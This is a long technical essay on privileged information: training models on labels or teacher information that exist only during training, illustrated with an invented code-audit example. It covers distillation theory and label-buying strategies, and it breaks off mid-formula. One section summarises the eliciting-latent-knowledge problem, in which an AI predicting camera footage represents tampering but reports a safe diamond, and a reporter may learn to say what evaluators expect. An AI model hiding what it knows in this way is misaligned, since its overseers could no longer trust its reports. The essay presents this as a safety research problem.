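# Training language models to predict properties that can be measured only during training

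## Properties that can be measured in training but not in use

In supervised machine learning, a model learns to predict a property of its inputs from examples for which somebody has already measured that property. Sometimes the people who build the model can measure the property for part of their data, at some expense or after a delay, while the people who later use the model cannot measure it at all. For example, a hospital knows which of last year's pneumonia patients died, but a doctor deciding tonight whether to admit a new patient doesn't know whether that patient will die. A model that could predict this from the information available to the doctor would be useful. The doctor could not check the prediction before deciding, however, so any reason to trust it would have to come from earlier training and testing.

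The model receives an input $x$ and estimates a target property $z$, a fact about $x$, usually by returning a probability. The training data includes measured values of $z$ for some examples, often only a few, but in use the model receives only $x$. The training data may also include other information. *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) treats each training example as a triplet of an input, a label, and extra information from a teacher. In the paper's example, the input is an image of a biopsy, the label states whether the tissue is cancerous, and the extra information is the report an oncologist wrote while inspecting the image. Both the report and the measured value of $z$ are training-only information, which most of the literature calls privileged information. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian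 Approach* (2026) states the defining restriction of the problem, which is that such information may change how a predictor is learned but not what information the predictor may use after deployment.

### Why the measurement is missing in use

Properties usually go unmeasured in use because the measurements are "expensive or slow to collect", a phrase from the abstract of *Coupled Training with Privileged Features and Unlabeled Data*, a 2026 conference paper. A more serious obstacle is that no one can observe some properties directly, either in training or afterwards.

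Some properties are too expensive to measure everywhere. Satellite images cover the whole globe, but people have to find out what is on the ground. *In-N-Out* (2020) describes how labels are scarce in some African countries because there is no money for expensive field surveys, so a model has to extrapolate from surveyed places to places with different terrain. Measurement can also be impractical for reasons other than money. *Mind the Nuisance* (2014) considers a diagnosis system whose extra training data would be "impractical, unethical, or outright illegal" to obtain for later patients. Expense is the mildest obstacle because the builder can often choose which examples to pay for. If the choice is random, the labelled examples resemble the rest. The satellite problem is hard because the surveyed countries were not chosen at random.

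Some properties can't be measured in use because they become known too late. *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* (Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell, 1996) used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals, 10.9% of whom died. Thirty of the measurements, such as age and pulse, were available before admission. Another 35, mostly blood counts and other lab results, were available only afterward, too late to help decide whether to admit the patient. The property to be predicted, death, was also known only after that decision. In *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the delay is only seconds. A robot must choose an action before it can see the outcome, but recorded demonstrations include the later camera frames, which a teacher can use during training.

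When a property can be measured only after a delay, labels for old cases become available without extra effort. But the records may still be unrepresentative. Every patient in the pneumonia database had been hospitalised, so the data include no patients whom the doctor sent home, though the model is supposed to help doctors decide whom to admit.

No one observes a person's emotional state directly, so researchers work from ratings and other indirect signs. *From the Lab to the Wild* (2023) trains a model of emotion using several kinds of recording available in the laboratory, then has it predict from ordinary camera footage alone. An AI system's beliefs are also not directly observable. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, says that there is no surefire way to recover what a trained model believes, and that the most common approach is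 some variation on asking it.

For a property of this kind, spending more money or time does not produce a random sample of gold labels, meaning results from a trustworthy measurement. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this point about situations too complicated for people to follow. Human evaluators would often answer wrongly in these situations, so there is no way to generate reliable training data for them. Reliable labels exist only for simpler situations, so the model has to apply what it learned there to the complicated ones, and nobody can measure how well it does so.

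### A worked example: auditing code

This example and its numbers are invented. A software company has 100,000 code patches, which are small changes to a program, and 5% of them hide a security flaw. A reviewer has labelled every patch, catching 60% of the flaws and raising no false alarms. These verdicts are cheap labels, meaning that they are affordable but sometimes wrong. A full audit is always right, so its verdict is a gold label, but the company can afford only 2,000 audits. It picks the patches to audit at random, uses 1,500 for training and holds out the other 500 to test the model. In use, the model will see only the patch, without a reviewer's verdict or an audit.

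| | Patches | Flawed | Flaws the reviewer caught | Flaws the reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Audited, for training | 1,500 | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Audited, held out | 500 | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The counts in the two audited rows are averages, and the counts in a real sample would vary around them. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that calls every patch clean is right 95% of the time, and a perfect copy of the reviewer is right 98% of the time while missing 2,000 flaws. Of the 97,000 patches the reviewer passed, about 2.1% are flawed. There is no reason to expect the missed flaws to look like the caught ones, since a real reviewer would probably miss the subtle ones.

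### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The Qwen3 models choose among roughly 150,000 tokens, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026). The model writes text by drawing a token, appending it and repeating. One can get a prediction of $z$ by giving the model the patch, followed by a question such as "Does this patch contain a security flaw?", and using the probability of "yes" as the prediction.

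Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that lower a loss, which is a score for how wrong the output is. The common choice is cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the label is "flawed" and the model gave that 0.9, the loss is 0.11; if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the frequency of the label among the patches that it cannot tell apart. A model trained on a reviewer's verdicts therefore moves towards the probability that the reviewer would flag the patch, even where this differs from the probability that the patch is flawed. For a kind of flaw that the reviewer never catches, the probability of a flag is zero.

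Fine-tuning means further training of a model already trained on a large body of text, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate given answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Robert and Qader point out a weakness in each method. A model trained only to continue correct text drifts once its own text departs from it, and reinforcement learning has to judge hundreds of tokens by a single reward at the end. For the code patches, the source of the reward matters more than either weakness, because if the reviewer gives the reward, the model earns it by agreeing with the reviewer.

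Several of the training methods also need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution $q$ from a distribution $p$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes $v$, for instance all tokens. It is zero when the two agree, and its direction matters. Suppose that a teacher who has read the audit puts the chance of a flaw at 90%, and a student who sees only the patch puts it at 50%. With the teacher as $p$ the divergence is 0.37; with the student as $p$ it is 0.51. As Robert and Qader explain, minimising the forward version (teacher as $p$) pushes the student to cover everything the teacher considers likely, whereas the reverse version pushes it to settle on one of the likely options. The divergence can also serve as a penalty in reinforcement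 learning. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse divergence between student and teacher, where the number $\beta$ sets how closely the student must stay to the teacher.

Teacher and student are the two parties in distillation. The teacher, a model, supplies training targets, and the student learns to reproduce them. In the form that Lopez-Paz and colleagues use, the student minimises

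$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(y, f_s(x)) + \lambda\,\ell(s, f_s(x)),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $f_s(x)$ is the student's prediction, $y$ is the true label, $s$ is the teacher's probability and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The teacher's probabilities can teach more than the bare labels do, since a patch at 0.6 and a patch at 0.99 would both carry the label "flawed". In self-distillation, teacher and student are the same model, and only the teacher's copy of the input includes the extra information.

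A network's activations are the long lists of numbers that its layers compute between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these activations while the network stays fixed. To train a probe on the patches, one would run the 1,500 audited training examples through the model, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and fit a formula such as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ to the audit verdicts. Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training changes only $w$ and $b$.

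### Predicting, representing and reporting

Saying that a model "knows" about a flaw can mean several things. A model predicts $z$ well if its outputs match the gold labels on examples outside its training data. It represents $z$ if its activations carry enough information for a method such as a probe to recover $z$. It reports $z$ honestly if its answer to a question about $z$ is its own best guess.

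A model's answers can leave out information that its activations contain. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on all 100,000 of the reviewer's verdicts, and the reviewer always overlooks one type of flaw. The model's activations may still separate patches with this flaw from clean ones, because the difference was useful for learning about code in general. The model will nevertheless answer "clean", because every such patch was labeled "clean" in training. A probe fitted to the audit verdicts might find the flaw anyway. It is just as possible for a model to be perfectly honest but have a bad best guess. The 98% accuracy of a model that copies the reviewer doesn't show whether the model is honest, because the reviewer's verdict is correct on most patches.

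Christiano and colleagues built their report around a case where it would be dangerous for a model to represent something without reporting it. An AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. Its predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. If a plan lets a thief put a fake picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, yet its output shows a safe diamond. The report therefore adds a second output, trained to answer questions about what is really happening. But this output might learn to give the answers a human evaluator would infer from the footage, instead of answers based on the information in the predictor.

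Good prediction suggests that a model represents the relevant property internally, but how strongly it suggests this depends on the task. The predictor in the vault could hardly get the picture right while ignoring the tampering. Predicting code does not similarly require a language model to represent security flaws. The model might continue code quite well without distinguishing safe patches from unsafe ones. In that case, it has no hidden knowledge to report, and the audit labels have to teach it the distinction from scratch.

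### Where the idea comes from

The idea has two origins, and the older is purely practical. Caruana and de Sa, in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors* (1996), noted that a network can be trained to predict features available only for training cases as extra outputs. They also showed that some features help more as outputs than as inputs, even when they would be available in use. Caruana and colleagues had already used the pneumonia laboratory results as extra outputs. Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, named the general setting, replacing the earlier term "hidden" information with "privileged" information. They had in mind a human teacher who gives explanations and comparisons along with the examples. In one of their illustrations, as Gavrilov (2012) summarises it in *SVM+*, the task is to use today's symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year, when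 the training records also show how the symptoms developed over three months. Lopez-Paz and colleagues later connected this work to distillation.

Research on AI safety is the other source of the idea. In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote about semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system must behave well all the time although its overseers can evaluate only a small share of what it does. The 2021 report dealt instead with properties that people cannot check. The Alignment Research Center, which produced it, described the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In 2026 privileged information became prominent again in the training of language models, when several groups proposed at almost the same time that a model that has seen a worked solution or an error message should teach a copy of itself that has not.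 Robert and Qader trace the principle to Vapnik and Vashist and count more than two hundred works by August. Most of this work aims to improve models at tasks where success can be checked, such as mathematics and using software tools. Even there, *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) regards the best content and form of the extra information as undecided.

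## Whether the input contains enough to predict the property

After training, a model computes its answer from the input alone, so it gives two identical inputs the same probabilities. If one has the property and the other doesn't, the model can't be certain and right about both. No training method changes this, so it is worth checking what the input contains before paying for labels or building a teacher.

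Suppose, in the code example, that a patch passes text typed by a user to a function in another file. The patch is safe only if that function checks the text. The auditor opened the other file, but the model sees only the patch. If 30% of the patches that look like this are flawed, the best answer the model can give is a 30% chance that this one is flawed.

That answer is still useful because only 5% of all patches are flawed. Auditing 100 of these would find about 30 flawed patches, compared with about 5 in a random hundred. Inputs seldom determine a property completely, so what matters in practice is how much they narrow the possibilities.

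### What the best student learns

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a proposition that shows what a student can learn from a teacher with access to information missing from the student's input, such as an audit that covers what the patch leaves out. In the paper, the teacher is given the solution to a mathematics problem and outputs probabilities for each next token, but the argument holds for any kind of answer.

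Let $x$ be what the student sees, $r$ the hidden information and $a$ an answer. The teacher gives the answer probability $q(a \mid x, r)$ and the student gives it $p(a \mid x)$. Several values of $r$ may be compatible with the same $x$, and training minimises the forward KL divergence averaged over them:

$$L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot \mid x, r)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

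The best student is the teacher averaged over the hidden information, $\bar q(a \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid x}[q(a \mid x, r)]$. Its remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information $I(A; R \mid X = x)$, which measures how much the teacher's answer depends on the hidden information once the input is fixed.

To prove it, first write out the divergence:

$$L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid x}\Big[\sum_a q(a \mid x, r)\log q(a \mid x, r)\Big] - \sum_a \bar q(a \mid x)\log p(a \mid x).$$

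The average $\bar q$ appears in the last sum because $\log p(a \mid x)$ is the same for every $r$, so the averaging affects only $q$. Now subtract $\sum_a \bar q \log \bar q$ from the first part and add it to the second:

$$L(p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\bar q)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p).$$

The student $p$ appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions agree, so the best choice is $p = \bar q$. This leaves the first term, which is the definition of the mutual information.

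Suppose the teacher gives "flawed" a probability of 1 for the 30% of patches that are flawed and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.3. The table shows the loss for several answers that a student might learn to give, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Student's probability of a flaw | Loss on a flawed patch | Loss on a clean patch | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
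| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.643 |

The minimum is 0.611, which is $-0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7$. More data doesn't lower it. With 50 audited patches of this kind, the student's estimate of the 30% would typically be off by about 6 percentage points, and with 5,000 by less than 1, but in both cases it would be approaching 0.3, not 0 or 1. A larger student doesn't lower the minimum either. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove in *PAST* that limiting which functions the student can compute changes how closely it can approach $\bar q$ but leaves $\bar q$ as the target. Adding the other file to the input would help.

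The same decomposition appeared five months before Hossain and colleagues' paper, as a theorem by Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*.

### What the remaining loss does and doesn't measure

The remaining loss measures only how much the teacher relies on hidden information, not how accurate the student is. If a more cautious teacher assigns 0.9 to the flawed patches and 0.1 to the clean ones, the remaining loss falls to 0.316 nats, about half of what it was. But the best student now predicts 0.34, which is further from the true frequency of 0.3. If the teacher ignored the audit altogether, no loss would remain, but the student would learn nothing from the audit.

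A teacher can also fail to transfer anything when the input contains all that the student needs. Feng and colleagues prove that for any answer of two or more steps, there is a task on which the teacher always succeeds but its average advice matches what the student already does. In one such task, the model must write ten digits, each 0 or 1, that are all the same. A student that writes at random succeeds once in 512 attempts. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's own attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so following its advice always succeeds. But the student must choose its earlier digits before the last one is written. Averaged over both possible last digits, the advice is split evenly between 0 and 1 at every position, just like the student's random choices, so the student learns nothing even though the task is trivial. An informed teacher's success is therefore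 poor evidence that a student will improve.

The proposition applies only to forward KL. Under reverse KL, the best student is a different average, the geometric mean rescaled to sum to 1, and if the teacher is completely certain, the loss is infinite whatever the student answers. Hossain and colleagues also point out that the usual training code caps each token's contribution, so the result doesn't describe that code exactly.

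Their more important caveat is that each problem in their data has one fixed solution, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle work out the hidden information from the problem. The same is true of most code. Two patches are hardly ever identical, and the 30% may be an average over patches that a better model could tell apart, in which case a larger student would help a great deal. The 0.611 nats are a hard floor only if the deciding fact is missing from the input, as with the function in the other file.

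It is hard to tell from experiments whether a student has reached such a floor. Yang and colleagues compared a teacher that saw a reference solution with a separate, larger teacher that saw only what the student saw. The divergence between teacher and student fell steadily with the larger teacher. With the teacher that saw the solution, it dropped for a few steps and then levelled off close to where it had started. They interpret this plateau as the mutual information. That may be right, but a plateau could also mean that training has stalled for some other reason, because Hossain and colleagues trace more than half of the gap in one small model to the format of the prompt, which a student can learn.

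Yang and colleagues also explain why the remaining loss can do harm. On average, training pushes the student towards $\bar q$, but each example pulls it towards the answer implied by that example's hidden information. In the code example, a flawed patch pulls the answer towards 1 and a clean one towards 0. A model with enough weights can fit these individual pulls by memorising which training patches were flawed. Its training loss then drops below 0.611 nats, but its loss on new patches does not. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on validation problems peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, and the student referred increasingly often to a "reference solution" it had not been shown.

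### Why hidden information can still speed up learning

Even if hidden information can't raise the ceiling, it may help a student approach it with fewer examples. This was Vapnik's original claim. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) starts from bounds on how far a learned rule's error on new data can exceed its error on the $n$ training examples. The bounds depend on $n$ and on the capacity $h$ of the family of rules the learner chooses from. Capacity here is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. The bound is of order $h/n$ if some rule in the family fits the training data without error, and of order $\sqrt{h/n}$ otherwise.

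In Vapnik and Izmailov's comparison, the same guarantee takes 320 examples at the fast rate and 100,000 at the slow one. Halving the excess takes twice as many examples at the fast rate and four times as many at the slow one, so a company that had 1,500 audits would need 3,000 or 6,000 respectively.

Vapnik and Izmailov explain the gap using the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with a flat boundary and leaves the widest possible margin on either side. When no boundary separates the classes, the method gives each training example a slack, the amount by which the boundary misses it. The learner then has to estimate the $N$ coordinates of the boundary and $n$ slacks from only $n$ examples. They guess that these extra unknowns cause the slow rate. To support the guess, they imagine an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best rule in the family. With these slacks,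 the excess error shrinks at the fast rate, of order $1/n$, but the error still converges to that of the best rule.

No real teacher knows the slacks, but a human auditor can write that a patch is a rare exception from which nobody should generalise. The SVM+ method therefore fits two functions at once, a rule that uses $x$ and a correcting function that estimates the slacks from the hidden information. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) describes the hidden information as a proxy for the oracle.

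The fast rate isn't automatic for SVM+, because its guarantee includes the error of the correcting function. In standard situations, that error shrinks only at the slow rate, $\sqrt{h^*/n}$, where $h^*$ is the capacity of the family of correcting functions. A simple correcting function can make the bound smaller at a given $n$ without changing the rate. For a faster rate, the teacher has to choose hidden information from which the slacks are unusually easy to learn. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that a good teacher can do this.

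Lopez-Paz and colleagues make a similar argument for distillation. In their analysis, a teacher helps if its own task is simple, if it gets closer to the truth than the student could alone, and if the student learns from the teacher faster than the slow rate. They assume the third condition and argue that it should usually hold because the teacher's probabilities carry more information than labels alone. They expect the largest benefit when data is scarce. Less is known about neural networks. *Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout* (2018) derives the fast rate for networks that classify images, but again with an oracle, and leaves open whether ordinary training would find the oracle's solution.

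*On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) shows the importance of keeping the correcting function simple. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. In the paper's privileged version, the learner also chooses a correcting function, which uses the hidden information to mark some training examples to be ignored. The learner picks the rule and correcting function that together minimise the number of examples ignored or misclassified. Earlier guarantees for this method assumed that the capacity of the pair is the sum of the two capacities. Sharoni and Sabato constructed a counterexample in which both families have capacity $d$ but the pair has capacity $3d$ rather than $2d$.

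They found that the error guarantee with hidden information can be better than the one without it only if $d^*$, the capacity of the functions of the hidden information, is at most about 2.25 times $d$, the capacity of the ordinary rules. In their example of a bad case, a classifier must work from low-resolution images, and the hidden information is the high-resolution versions. This is a problem for the whole approach, since people usually collect hidden information because it is richer than the input. By the same logic, a one-word note that a patch is untypical is more likely to help than the full text of its audit.

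However, the result compares worst-case guarantees, and a method with a worse guarantee may well do better on real data. It also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum number of errors. Language models minimise cross-entropy in small steps, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that hidden information could help there by identifying outliers that would otherwise distort the loss. The theory gives good reason to try hidden information when there are few labels, but it is not a sound basis for calculating how many audits a language model will save.

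### Hidden information that the student could reconstruct

Robert and Qader borrow a criterion from roboticists, who have faced a practical version of this problem for years. Under this criterion, hidden information is safe to teach from if the student could reconstruct it from the inputs it receives in use, and harmful if the student would have to assume or memorise it.

In *Learning by Cheating*, a driving program that sees the exact layout of the scene teaches another that has only a camera. This works because the second program can recover the layout from the image. Weihs and colleagues analysed teachers that act on information their students can't get. They showed that a student imitating such a teacher averages over the missing information, which can produce provably poor behaviour. In a method called RMA, the student learns to reconstruct the hidden information from its own history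 instead of copying actions that depend on it.

Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a formal condition: imitation can be exact if the teacher's action is independent of its extra observations once the student's observation is fixed. If two states look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, some loss always remains. The student doesn't have to reconstruct all the hidden information, only the part that changes what the teacher does. In their biopsy example, Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that predicting an oncologist's whole report from an image is probably harder than deciding whether the tissue is cancerous. A student that can't reproduce the report may therefore still be able to learn the diagnosis.

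Sometimes a student could obtain the missing information by acting. Mammadov and colleagues use a maze in which the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares and the student sees only three squares ahead. The student would have to turn to see the others, but the teacher never needs to turn, so copying it doesn't teach the student to look. A language model that can open files is in a similar position when the missing information is in a file the teacher has already read, since the teacher doesn't need to open it.

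Robert and Qader also rank kinds of hidden information by risk for training on mathematical reasoning. They rank the final answer as the riskiest, but warn that the literature only partly supports the ranking. The ranking doesn't carry over directly to predicting a property, because a gold label is a final answer and training on gold labels is ordinary supervised learning. When the output is a single probability, averaging over what the student can't see produces the desired 30%. The danger is in longer answers. If the teacher writes explanations, a student that imitates them perfectly will confidently state in 30% of cases that the function in the other file fails to check its input, even though the student hasn't seen that file.

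### A test to run before training

One can test whether the input is informative with little compute by fitting small predictors to a sample with gold labels and comparing their losses on unseen examples. For the code patches, the 1,500 training audits are enough for a first look, and the 500 held-out audits should stay unused until the final test. Five-fold cross-validation on the 1,500 fits each predictor to four fifths of the audits and scores it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every fifth has been scored.

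The baseline is a predictor that ignores the patch and always predicts 5%. Its average loss is 0.199 nats. The company can compare this with predictors given the patch, such as a simple classifier on word counts and a probe on the activations of an existing language model. It also helps to fit a predictor given both the patch and the hidden information, which here is the other files the auditor opened, but not the audit's verdict, since that is the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best predictor from the patch alone has a loss of 0.150 and the one with the files has a loss of 0.060. The patch then removes about a quarter of the uncertainty, and the files remove a good deal more. The company should try to include the files in the input. If it can't, it should expect a student given only patches to have a higher loss than the predictor with the files.

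A loss clearly below the baseline shows that the input contains information about the property, but not that the information will remain useful. For example, a predictor may have learned that one team writes most of the flawed patches, a pattern that stops helping when the team changes. The result also applies only to cases like those in the sample, so if people can measure the property only in easy cases, the test can't establish how informative the input is in hard ones.

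A poor score is harder to interpret, because the input may lack the information, the predictor may be too weak, or it may have had too few labels. For example, the digits of a 600-digit number determine whether it is the product of exactly two primes, but no small classifier would learn to tell from examples. Chance also affects the score, because 1,500 audits contain only about 75 flaws. If a predictor catches 60% of those, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 49% and 71%.

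Further checks help to separate these explanations. If the loss is still falling as the predictors are trained on more of the audits, more labels are likely to help. If a probe on a larger language model does clearly better than one on a smaller model, the information is probably in the patch but hard to extract. Researchers can also ask an experienced auditor to judge some patches without opening any other file, and search the sample for nearly identical patches with different verdicts. Many such pairs would suggest that the deciding fact is outside the patch, if a second audit confirms the verdicts.

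## Buying labels for a property that is expensive to measure

Once a company knows that its patches contain some information about security flaws, it must decide which patches to audit and what to do with the reviewer's cheaper verdicts. In the code example, 1,500 random training audits find about 30 flaws that the reviewer missed. A model could learn to find such flaws only from these examples.

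Mixing these audits into the verdicts would mostly waste them. Suppose the company replaces the verdict with the audit result wherever it has one, then trains on all the patches together. Of the about 2,000 patches with a flaw that the reviewer missed, only 30 would be labelled "flawed". Even a model that could recognise such patches perfectly would learn to give them a 1.5% probability of being flawed. The company needs to use the two kinds of label differently.

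### A cascade of labels

Paul Christiano described one in 2016. The builder ranks the available measurements by price. Many examples get the cheapest label, fewer get the next one as well, and only a few get all of them, including the gold label. At each level, a model learns to predict the next label up. For predicting a property, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Give every example the cheapest label. Pick a random subset for the next measurement, a random subset of that subset for the one after, and so on up to the gold label.
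2. Take the examples that have two neighbouring labels, and train a predictor of the more expensive label from the input and the cheaper label.
3. Use this predictor to fill in the more expensive label, as a probability, for the examples that lack it. Repeat at the next level.
4. Train the final model to predict the top label from the input alone, because in use it will have none of the labels.

With one cheap label $y$ and the target property $z$, the cascade relies on the identity

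$$P(z=1 \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,P(z=1 \mid x, y).$$

The reviewer in the example raises no false alarms, so every flagged patch is flawed and the identity becomes

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid x) = P(\text{flag} \mid x) + P(\text{pass} \mid x)\,P(\text{flaw} \mid x, \text{pass}).$$

The verdicts include 3,000 caught flaws and the audits only 45, so the model can learn the probability of a flag from the verdicts. The audits are needed only for the last factor, the probability that a passed patch is flawed. This factor is hard to learn because only 30 of the 1,455 audited patches that the reviewer passed are flawed. If the predictor learns only the average from them, it assigns a 2.1% chance of a flaw to every passed patch, and the final model ranks patches exactly as a copy of the reviewer would.

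A cascade therefore helps only if each label is much cheaper than the next and informative about it, and if the relation between the two is easier to learn than the property itself. A second engineer who spends an hour on each patch might make a good middle level, but if she misses the same flaws as the first reviewer, her labels add cost and almost no information. The sample at each level must also include cases where the cheaper label is wrong. If a company audited only flagged patches, it would find that the reviewer was always right. Errors also accumulate up the cascade, because a predictor often has to work from filled-in labels at the level below.

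*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested something close to a two-level cascade. The gold labels were people's choices between two answers. A probe trained on 500 of them labelled further examples, and a language model was then trained on the probe's labels. The language model did about as well as one trained directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 gold labels, so using the probe reduced the number of gold labels needed by a factor of two to five. I would expect a smaller reduction for a property that the model's activations don't already represent.

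### Choosing which patches to audit

Suppose the company also has a scanner, a program that scores patches for suspicious patterns, and that the highest-scoring tenth of patches contains half of the missed flaws. In that tenth, 10% of patches have a missed flaw, compared with 1.1% of the rest. The table shows how many missed flaws 1,500 audits would find on average.

| Audits | Found in the scanner's top tenth | Found elsewhere | Total |
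|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 random | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 750 random, 750 from the top tenth | 82.5 | 7.5 | 90 |
| 1,500 from the top tenth | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Splitting the budget puts three times as many missed flaws in the training data as random audits alone, but half as many from outside the top tenth, which are the flaws that both the reviewer and the scanner miss. If these flaws come in ten equally common kinds, the chance that a given kind is absent from the sample is 47% with a split budget and 22% with random audits. Spending the whole budget on the top tenth finds the most flaws, but the training data then contains no examples from outside it.

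Without a scanner, builders commonly use uncertainty sampling. The builder trains a first model on the existing labels, buys labels for the examples where the model's predicted probability is closest to 50%, retrains it and repeats. This is a form of active learning, in which a model guides the choice of examples to label. Uncertainty sampling works badly when the first model is confidently wrong.

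Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, of which 1.3% were hate speech against a religious group. The starting set had 50 examples of such hate speech, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. After several rounds of uncertainty sampling, the classifier found only 2% of the hate speech against other religions, less than with random sampling. Discriminative active learning, which picks the comments least like those already labelled, found 55%. This difference wasn't visible in the overall scores, where discriminative active learning was not significantly different from the best method. With every method, at least four out of five flagged comments were false positives. In a similar test on news articles, almost every method found the omitted group, so a biased starting set isn't always this damaging.

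The code company's initial labels are also biased, because the only flaws it knows about are the ones its reviewer catches. A model trained on the reviewer's verdicts would give many missed flaws a probability near zero, so uncertainty sampling would rarely select them. Uncertainty sampling seems to help little even in easier conditions. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested it on tasks with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at one budget, which was within the error bars, and made no difference at larger budgets.

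### Weighting the targeted audits

In the split sample, 6% of the audited patches have a missed flaw, three times the true rate. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If patch $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of entering the sample, its loss $\ell_i$ counts $1/\pi_i$ times:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{audited}} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Averaged over all the samples the company might have drawn, each patch contributes $\pi_i \cdot \ell_i/\pi_i = \ell_i$, so the average estimate equals the average loss on all $N$ patches. The company audits 8.25% of the top tenth and 0.75% of the rest, which gives weights of about 12 and 133. Multiplying the 82.5 and 7.5 missed flaws by these weights gives the true figure of 1,000 in each part.

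The method fails for any patch that had no chance of selection. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show that leaving out such examples biases the estimate, and suggest picking at random some of the time. The 750 random audits give every patch a chance of selection.

Weighting also adds variance, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes. The company's estimate of the total number of missed flaws has a standard error of about 380 with the split sample, and it would be about 360 with 1,500 random audits. The split sample contains three times as many missed flaws, but its estimate is slightly worse because half of the total depends on seven or eight flaws that count 133 times each. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008) controls the variance to prove limits on how many labels the learner needs.

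If the company picks audits one at a time and updates its choice after each result, simple inverse weights no longer give an unbiased estimate. For the $m$-th of $M$ audits, picked with probability $q_m$ from the patches that remain, Farquhar and colleagues derive the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

When all remaining patches are equally likely, $q_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1.

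A better estimate of the loss doesn't always produce a better model. In the same paper, weighting improved a linear regression but made small neural networks for classifying images slightly worse. Overfitting makes the training loss too low, whereas choosing hard examples makes it too high, and in the networks the two biases partly cancelled. The paper recommends the weights for evaluation, where overfitting isn't an issue. The result for training may not carry over to language models, which are much larger and start out pretrained.

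A flexible model may also not need the weights if the scanner uses only the patch, because the flawed share among patches that look alike is then the same in the sample as everywhere else. This is no longer true if the scanner uses training-only information. For example, suppose 100 patches look identical to the model, but 30 are flawed because of a function in another file. A scanner that reads that file might put exactly those 30 in its top tenth. The company would then audit them 11 times as often as the other 70, and without weights the model would learn a flaw probability of about 82% instead of 30%. The weights therefore matter for training too in this case, so the company should record the selection probability of every audit. The 500 held-out audits need no weights because the company drew them at random, and it can later use them to correct its estimates.

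### Random and systematic errors in cheap labels

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which go in a consistent direction. A language model labeller makes systematic errors if, for example, it always misclassifies certain topics.

Suppose that labels flip at random with probability $\eta$, whatever the input. If the true probability of a flaw is $p$, the probability of the label "flawed" is

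$$\tilde p = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p.$$

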